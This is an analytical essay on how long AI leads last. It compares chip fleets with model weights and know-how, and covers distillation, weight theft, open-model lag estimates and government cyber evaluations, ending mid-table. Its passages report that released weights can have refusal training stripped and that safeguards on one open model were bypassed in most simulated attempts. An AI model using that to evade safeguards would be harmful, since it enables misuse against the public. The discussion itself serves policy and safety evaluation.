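# Chips or models: which kind of AI lead lasts, and what it can buy for safety

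## What an AI lead is made of

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States, or DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, build large general-purpose models and sell access to them. Commentators usually rank these companies, and the countries they work in, by how well their best models score on tests. But developers also need specialised chips to build and run their models, and a ranking by chips can look quite different.

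Suppose two developers have equally good models, but one has five times as many chips. Which is ahead, and for how long? The case is realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, judges in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in computing power in 2025, though both were among the leading developers.

The two developers tie on any test of what a single copy of the model can do, but the one with more chips can run about five times as many copies and try out more ideas for its next model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary on the competition between the United States and China, compares chips to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many products or sell them everywhere. On this view, the developer with more chips is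 ahead even while the models tie. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by a company with a commercial stake in the matter, puts the intelligence of the best model first and values chips largely because they produce better models. Both papers recommend that the United States protect its lead in chips, but they disagree about whether the chips are chiefly for running more copies now or building a better model later.

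### The terms

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit measures only arithmetic, but running a model also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Two groups of chips with the same H100e count can therefore differ a good deal in how many copies of a model they can run.

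An actor's **compute stock** is the installed and powered AI chips it can use at a given moment. Sales figures overstate it because chips take time to enter service. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were running, assuming chips enter service three months after they are sold.

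A developer's **fleet** is all the chips it uses, whether owned or rented. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of theirs from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A lab inside a large company gets only some of its parent's chips. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's.

Developers divide a fleet among training, experiments and inference:

- **Training** is the long computation that produces a finished model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose release in January 2025 startled investors, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).
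- **Experiment compute** is chip time that goes into testing research ideas, for instance running a new algorithm at several sizes to see whether its benefit survives as models grow. Experiments take most of the compute spending at AI laboratories. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with small budgets, spend much more on them than on final training runs.
- **Inference** is running a finished model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. The output comes in tokens, units of text somewhat shorter than a word on average, and a fleet's serving capacity is the number of tokens it can produce per second.

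**Model weights** are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the file that contains them and enough chips can run the model. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download that file, as Moonshot does with Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes a hypothetical in which Kimi K2.6 runs on every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chip in the world, of which there were 3.4 million at the end of 2025. A small cluster would run the same weights, so each copy would be just as capable, but fewer copies could work at once.

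**Know-how** covers the algorithms, data recipes and practical knowledge used to train and run models. It includes published work such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It also includes knowledge that is harder to write down, such as a laboratory's private sense of which experiments are worth the chip time.

**Diffusion** is the spread of a capability from the actor that had it first to others. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several other labs released their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

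**Distillation**, one of the routes by which capabilities spread, means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, without any access to the stronger model's weights. It passes on some abilities much better than others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), the smaller model scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%.

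### Why chips and files behave differently

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and excludable if its holder can keep other people from using it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on how governments might regulate AI through its hardware, points out that chips are both. A chip that is busy with one computation is not available for another. Google rents some of its chips to Anthropic, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* leaves them out of Google DeepMind's total. Whoever physically holds a chip can cut off a user by disconnecting the network or the power. Hackers may use a chip for a while, but the holder can cut them off once it notices them.

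A rival that wants more chips must also wait for somebody to make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. The largest data centers take between two and five years to build.

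Renting chips is much faster. In May 2026 Anthropic, whose revenue and usage had grown far beyond its plans, took the entire capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), the deal provided more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. No factory could have delivered that many so quickly. SpaceX's AI arm could spare them because it had already moved its own training to a newer site. But access to rented chips depends on the contract. Willison (2026) points out in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Elon Musk reserved the right to take the chips back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, and presumably Musk would decide what counts as harm.

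Weights and know-how are information, and information costs almost nothing to copy. A developer whose weights are stolen still has the original file, but cannot stop the thief from using the copy. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, writes that well-resourced state-backed hackers can already steal weights and that AI companies cannot prevent it.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates compute high on excludability, trained models medium and algorithms low. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. AI developers have responded to the difficulty of keeping algorithms from others by publishing less, which slows copying but does not stop researchers from changing employers or talking to each other.

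A rival that copies a leader's method or model can still be behind. If it learns a method the day it appears, it must launch its own training run, which may take three months, and must usually spend time finding out which details matter. If it steals the weights, it skips that work but needs chips to run them on. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China steals both finished weights and algorithmic secrets from American companies but never fully closes the gap, because it has fewer chips. The scenario is an argument rather than evidence, and it assumes that chips decide who leads. Still, it seems right that a rival could steal a model as capable as the leader's and be unable to run as many copies of it.

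Chips leak too. Smugglers have probably moved chips equivalent to hundreds of thousands of H100s into China, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But somebody had to manufacture each smuggled chip, and its first holder no longer has it.

| | Chips | Model weights | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rival copy it? | No; someone must build each one | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes, though practical skill takes time to learn |
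| Can a rival rent it? | Yes | It can buy the model's output without getting the file | Only by hiring or paying the people who have it |
| Can a thief take it remotely? | No; intruders can use chips until the holder expels them | Yes, and the holder keeps the original | In part: code and documents, but not experience |
| Can a government or landlord seize it? | Yes | It can take a copy, but other copies survive | Hardly |
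| What makes it lose value? | Newer chips and the growth of other fleets | Better models, including free ones | Publication, staff moves and newer methods |

### How a lead ages, and how it might grow

The last row of the table matters as much as the others, because a developer can lose its advantage even if nobody takes anything from it. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If the developer with five times the chips stopped adding to its fleet, and its rival's fleet grew at that rate, the two would be level in about 21 months. Leaders normally keep buying chips, so this figure indicates how quickly they must add them to stay ahead. Model weights become outdated faster. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had six to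 seven months earlier.

Each of these assets helps produce the others. Chips let a developer run the experiments that yield know-how, chips and know-how together yield better weights, and good weights bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage therefore compounds into an algorithmic one. Epoch AI is more cautious, and guesses that developers with a tenth of the compute can use distillation to narrow the gap several-fold but probably cannot close it.

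Past technological leads have mostly eroded. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a modelling study of competition between a leader and a follower, cites Britain's monopoly in machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors, both of which gave way to imitation. An AI lead might instead grow through a "hardware moat", in which the leader earns more from AI, spends the income on chips, and so earns more again, even if its AI models spread fairly freely. Across the study's 4,000 simulations with varied assumptions, between 40% and 60% ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's and the gap still widening. In 96% of those cases, better AI was also speeding up AI research. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached that outcome by accumulation alone, nearly all of them through the hardware moat. In this model, at least, chips and income seldom make a lead permanent without faster AI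 research. The model also tracks the incomes of two blocs, so its results may not apply to two companies.

### Companies and countries

A lead between companies and a lead between countries can change independently. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it gained the use of more than 220,000 chips that another American company gave up, so the American total did not change. A company can lose its advantage over domestic rivals through a single contract, or because a few researchers resign.

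Governments can forbid the sale of chips, or of the machines that make them, to other countries. IFP argues that policy can have a lasting effect on access to compute, but not on access to algorithms or training data. Still, sales bans don't block all access to chips across borders. According to the White House, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips that it reached through cloud services in Thailand.

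A country's total computing power is also a poor guide to how much any one company has. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, but American developers share the American portion with each other and with many other users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI together probably had less than a quarter of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. A Chinese developer with strong state backing could concentrate China's smaller stock on one project and face a much narrower gap than the national one. The United States could also keep a wide lead in chips for years while the leading company changed several times.

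### Why it matters for safety how long a lead lasts

A leader may want to use its advantage for safety work before it builds more dangerous systems. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "burning a lead": a developer gets far enough ahead that it can slow down alone and work on safety without falling behind. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, adds that the developer has only as much time as its lead provides, which may not be much if everyone is racing, and that time still matters even if AI systems do most of the safety research. A head start in models shrinks as the leader waits. If it is eight months long, six months of restraint leave two, or fewer if the leader's methods leak in the meantime. A developer with equal models and five times the chips has no such head start, but it could match its rival's entire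 effort with a fifth of its chips and use the rest for safety research, for as long as the ratio held. (This generously assumes that equal chips bring equal progress and that paying customers can do without the other four fifths.) IFP makes a similar case for countries, arguing that a longer American lead would let US companies shift compute from automated AI development to research on security and on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Before it commits, a leader needs to know what it will have left when the safety work is done. It would still have its chips, though somewhat out of date, but it could not recover the months it had used from a head start in models.

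## How models and methods reach rivals

How quickly rivals catch up with the leader's models depends on what they can get from the leader and how much work remains after that. At one extreme, a rival knows only that a capability is possible and must find the method itself, and at the other, it has a copy of the leader's weights. Published papers, former employees and a model's answers to paying customers fall between these extremes.

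Most followers also have far fewer chips than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI argues that followers can narrow the gap by getting more out of each chip only if the improvement helps them more than it helps the leaders. A new method that makes everyone's chips go twice as far would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

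A follower could overtake the leaders only by inventing better methods, because copying can at best bring it level. A shortage of chips may help a little by pushing researchers toward risky ideas that save a lot of computation. DeepSeek invented MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it writes, and GRPO, a form of trial-and-error training that uses less computation. But leaders can test more ideas and pay more for talent. An early-career researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about twice as much as one at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Some methods also save a larger share of computation on bigger training runs. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, the scaling laws that predict how such models improve with size, and reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks developers with more computing power probably find new methods faster, which leaves followers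 relying mainly on what they can get from others.

### Ideas, papers and people

When one laboratory shows that something works, its rivals learn that the effort is worthwhile, even if they learn nothing else. Epoch AI compares this effect to the four-minute mile. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's preview of o1, using perhaps a tenth of the training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Both teams knew what to aim for and had some hints about how to get there, but they still had to work out the method, gather the data and run the training.

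Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe the competition between open and closed models as a series of cycles in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* A leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model, others work out what it did, and the gap closes. They ran a set of tests typical of the time for each of three periods. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model. In the current period, when developers compete over agents that carry out long computer tasks, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period. Three periods are weak evidence for a trend, and the six months GLM-5.2 took is well over half of 8.5. The catch-up time also measures only how long a follower takes to match the model that opened the period, and by then the leader has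 usually released something better.

A rival can learn the method from a published paper, as well as the result to aim for. It still has to get the method working at its own scale. MiniMax and Zhipu AI's heavy spending on experiments suggests that reading other people's papers saves a developer little of that work. Leaders read the papers too, and they can examine a follower's open models in detail.

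Researchers who change employers can't take the chips with them, but they do bring some of what the papers leave out, such as which approaches failed and why. Some have moved from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a smaller French developer. But others leave universities for the richest companies, and the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay.

Epoch AI doubts that the movement of ideas and people does much to close a tenfold gap, because they move in both directions. That seems a little hasty, since a laboratory with better methods has more to lose from an exchange than one with worse methods. Delay is a stronger reason for doubt, because the leader keeps improving while a follower spends months on its own training run.

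### Learning from a rival's answers

Developers sell access to their best models, so a rival can buy answers in bulk and train its own model on them. People in the industry loosely call this distillation. Strictly, distillation means training a "student" model on the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token, but customers normally see only the text. The rival gets worked examples of good answers, but must supply its own starting model and the chips to train it.

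To test how much of R1's ability passes to other models through its outputs, DeepSeek used those outputs to train several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family from its Chinese competitor Alibaba. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model's size is the number of parameters it uses per token.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
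|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH, but it shows little learning on GPQA, where each question has four options and guessing earns 25%. By Epoch AI's reading, distillation made it possible to reach a given MATH score with a hundredth or less of the usual pre-training compute (the computation for the first and longest stage of training), but it reduced the compute needed for a given GPQA score only several-fold. A developer can therefore copy one narrow skill with little compute, but it cannot match the leader's model at everything that way.

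The evidence on broad ability is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. OpenAI probably made GPT-5 mini by distilling GPT-5 into a model with several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI's mini models do worse on questions that require remembering facts. The Olmo 3 case measures savings in data and the GPT-5 mini case measures savings in parameters, and neither converts neatly into savings in compute.

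Based on this evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it. If "several" means three to five, a two- or threefold gap remains. Distillation meets Epoch AI's condition better than the other routes it considers, because a leader can learn little from a weaker model's answers. But reasoning well in many settings usually also takes large-scale trial-and-error training, which a follower must build and pay for itself. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use.

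A rival can distill a model from relatively few of its answers, and about 4 billion tokens are enough for R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and by one estimate MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens this way. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of its training. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and even if its accusation is entirely correct, it doesn't show how much of their progress came from Claude.

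### Getting the weights

When a developer releases its weights openly, a rival gets the finished model. In the summer of 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from a public website, loaded them onto rented Nvidia chips with Zhipu AI's recommended settings, and checked the setup by reproducing two of the company's published scores. A rival can do the same and then train the model further, as DeepSeek did with Alibaba's.

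A model's weights file does not include instructions for making the next model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. Followers also can't count on developers to keep releasing weights. DeepSeek's success with R1 prompted Baidu, another Chinese company, to start releasing them, but Meta has backed away from openness since its chief executive argued publicly for it in 2024. The leaders keep their best models closed, so open release mostly spreads what a follower has already achieved, including to companies and governments that could never have trained such a model themselves. After release, the developer cannot recall the weights, and anyone who has them can remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

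Theft would give a rival the same kind of file for the leader's best model, even one the leader has never sold. Theft meets Epoch AI's condition better than anything else, since the thief avoids the whole cost of training and the leader gets nothing in return. It also avoids the weaknesses of distillation, because the thief gets all of the model's capabilities rather than the sample of answers a customer gets. The thief can also distill the model in the strict sense, by reading its probabilities directly.

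The thief must still find enough chips to run the model and, unless it also steals the software, write its own for an unfamiliar design. A stolen model matches the leader's on the day of the theft but falls behind when the leader finishes its successor, unless the thief breaks in again or took the code and research notes along with the model. If IFP is right that state-backed hackers can already carry out such a theft, a leader that plans to use its head start for safety work has to allow for losing most of it overnight, which could not happen through the slower routes.

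### How far behind followers are

Researchers can't easily observe how much each route contributes, but they can measure the capability lag, which is how long followers take to catch up. They score many models on the same benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), combine the results into a single scale, and check how much earlier the leader reached the follower's level.

Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. Kimi K2.6, an open model, scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April 2026. Among closed models, GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November, so closed models had passed Kimi K2.6's level at least five months earlier. But the scores are uncertain, and Kimi K2.6's could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. Epoch AI therefore recalculates the index many times from random resamples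 of the data. If an open model scores higher than a closed one in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch AI considers the closed model not clearly ahead and treats the two as level. By this test, the best open model was four months behind on average, based on comparisons for every day from January to late May 2026. The lag is six months if the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

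Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14 months. It found an average lag of only three months for open models over nearly the same period. Part of the difference is because Meta, an American company, made some of the best early open models.

CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model released in April 2026, about eight months behind the American frontier. It borrowed its method from school testing, where examiners estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model succeeds with probability

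p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

so a model facing a task exactly at its level succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, and sees which earlier American model had a similar θ. For DeepSeek V4 Pro that was GPT-5, from August 2025. DeepSeek's own published tests put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

The eight months depend a good deal on which tests CAISI chose and how it weighted them. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on one of the two science tests. It lost clearly on three others:

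- 46% against 63% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles
- 44% against 60% on PortBench, in which a model rewrites programs in another language
- 32% against 46% on a set of hacking challenges

CAISI weights five subjects equally and tests abstract reasoning only with ARC-AGI-2, so one set of puzzles counts for a fifth of the result. It also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the challenges. But CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which of its results to publish. Both have an interest in the answer, CAISI as an arm of the American government and DeepSeek as the seller of the model. The model's actual lag is probably between two and eight months, and closer to eight for work unlike the well-known tests.

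Developers can't easily train on the questions in PortBench, which is private, or ARC-AGI-2, which is nearly so. A 2026 study of 17 benchmarks compared when closed and open models first passed given scores. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern within a single subject. It scored 75% on a public test of software repairs, not far below GPT-5.5's 81%, but 42% on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

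The obvious explanation is that developers train their models toward the public tests, deliberately or not. However, the lag measured on private tests may be too high. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret usually run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower a model's scores. Some closed developers have also had access to supposedly private questions, which would make their models appear to reach each score earlier. Many public tests have also become too easy to show who is ahead, as when every good model scores above 90% on a mathematics test.

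Governments worry most about AI's cyber skills and test them with their own tasks. In the summer of 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag was four months on 70 narrow tasks and seven on simulated attacks on whole networks, where a model has to plan and act over many steps.

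Newer estimates for the autumn cover an even wider range. The October figure of six to seven months for cyber skills, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, refers to Zhipu AI's newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, calculated a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete. The latest figure, from December 3, is also the shortest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

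| Source | Which models | Measured on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese, 2023 to 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks, two not public | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| 17-benchmark comparison | Open, 2026 | Public and private tests | 4–6 months public, 8–10 private |
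| AISI | Open, summer 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | Open, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General index | 3 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they are taken on different dates. The lag is shortest on the day a new open model comes out, then grows by a day each day until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, although the model had not changed. An average over several months, such as Epoch AI's, will be longer than a figure taken on the day a strong model is released.

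It is harder to tell whether followers are gaining. AISI finds that the gap is narrowing, as do Cloutier and colleagues. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. CAISI put the gap at eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and at six for GLM-5.2 less than two months later, but it left the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles out of the second assessment, so part of that change may come from the choice of tests.

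All of these estimates measure how old a capability was when followers matched it. A leader deciding whether to slow down needs to know how long rivals will take to match what it has today, which could be very different after a sudden advance. AISI saw one of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warns that its estimate of four to seven months does not predict when open models will catch up.

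### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). It came third on the general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Until then, American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

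Some commentators concluded that the lead was gone. flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who argued that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi called the model very good but thought it was at least four months behind overall, and probably six. He also thought its benchmark scores overstated its ability.

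A week after the announcement, the British and American institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 reached the last stage on none of the 41 flaws, while the American models did so on 20.

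The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network with no defenders, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models completed it in six or seven of ten.

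The institutes call these results preliminary, and most of the evidence on writing exploits comes from one benchmark. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. That is the right way to compare the leaders' own abilities, but it overstates what the public could do with the same models. Even Opus 4.8, which Kimi K3 had beaten on most of the tests Moonshot chose, scored higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. Its score of 38% comes from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 earlier that month. Those runs are not quite comparable with the later ones, in which GLM-5.2 scored about three points higher.

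Distillation is one possible explanation. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a rival that collected Claude's answers would get plenty of ordinary programming and very few exploits. The test results are consistent with this explanation, and according to The Decoder they support it, but they would look much the same if Moonshot had simply put less effort into cyber training. Fable 5 had been on sale only since June, so its answers could probably have shaped only the last stages of training for a model announced in mid-July. Whatever the cause, Kimi K3's third place on a general index revealed little about its cyber ability, which is one of the abilities governments care about most.

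### What changes when the leader withholds a model

Rivals cannot distill a model that customers cannot use. Epoch AI lists this among the limits on how much distillation can help a follower, since leaders may keep their strongest models to themselves or share them only with chosen customers. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Only trusted defenders received access, and they used the model to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software.

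The head start lasted about five months. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic, found that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 also had strong cyber abilities, and that attackers could get around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a competitor's free model, but Epoch AI's result also suggests that GLM-5.3 has strong cyber abilities.

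Zhipu AI could hardly have learned this from Mythos Preview's answers, which were not for sale. It must have relied mainly on its own training, on published work or on weaker models. Those sources were enough even though the model was withheld, at least for a skill that a model can practise by trial and error, since an exploit either works or fails. Announcing the model may also have helped, because everyone then knew that the feat was possible. To get the full benefit of secrecy, a leader would have to keep the result secret too, and then it could not warn outside defenders.

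Withholding models also distorts the lag figures. Epoch AI rates only models with enough public test results, and Raschka counts from the day a closed model becomes publicly available, so neither accounts for what a company is using internally. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They calculate that if Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, Anthropic had it for 114 days before Fable came out. If a rival releases a matching model 90 days after the leader's release, and the leader had already had its model for 114 days, the leader had the model 204 days before the rival's release. That is nearly seven months, compared with three in the public record. If the rival also held its model back, that delay has to be subtracted.

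How far the scores of publicly available models fall short of the frontier depends on the subject. CAISI tested Mythos Preview while access to it was still restricted. It scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench the two were almost level, at 80% and 78%, and on the hacking challenges GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead. Someone who looked only at models on general sale would have badly underestimated the frontier in writing exploits but judged it about right in ordinary programming.

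A leader that wants to use part of its lead for safety research knows how good its own unreleased model is, but it has to guess what its rivals have but haven't released, and whether one of them has a copy of its weights.

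## How long a company's lead in chips lasts

A rival that steals or distills a leader's model does not get the leader's chips. But the leader has to keep buying chips to stay ahead, because everyone else is buying them very quickly.

### Keeping up with a growing stock

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Suppose a company uses 20% of the stock and stops adding chips while the stock goes on tripling. After t years its share is

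20% × (1/3)^t,

or 6.7% after one year and 2.2% after two. The company can still run as many copies of a model as before, but its rivals can run far more.

To hold its share, the company has to triple its fleet every year, which means buying 20% of all new chips. Two thirds of the computing power running at the end of the year is less than a year old, so a company's position depends mostly on its recent purchases. A newcomer that began the year with no chips and bought 30% of the new ones would end it with 20% of the stock, three times as much as the first company would have if it had stopped buying.

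The stock may not keep tripling each year. Sales have grown only 2.5-fold per year since the surge of 2023 ended, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If that continues, the stock's growth will slow toward the same rate. At that rate, the idle company's 20% would fall to 8% after one year and 3.2% after two. Developers can also grow faster than the world's stock. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, and a rival growing at that pace would erase an idle leader's fivefold lead in 14 months, compared with 21 at 2.5-fold growth.

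A chip keeps working for much longer than that. Leases give a rough idea of how long companies expect to use one, and Anthropic's leases of equipment from the chip company Broadcom run five years, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. But Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the same money spent on new chips at the end of a five-year lease would buy about 3.7 times as much computing power.

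Newer chips also do more with each unit of electricity. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while its electrical capacity grew a little over ninefold. A company that cannot get more electricity can still add computing power by replacing old chips. Old chips probably fall behind even faster at running agents, because the world's capacity for that work has grown faster than the H100e count.

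### Who was using how many chips

Epoch AI has estimated the chip fleets of the five developers it believes had the most computing power at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which merged with SpaceX in February 2026.

| Developer | Middle estimate (million H100e) | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Nearly all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Mostly its parent's |
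| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Nearly all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly its parent's, some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

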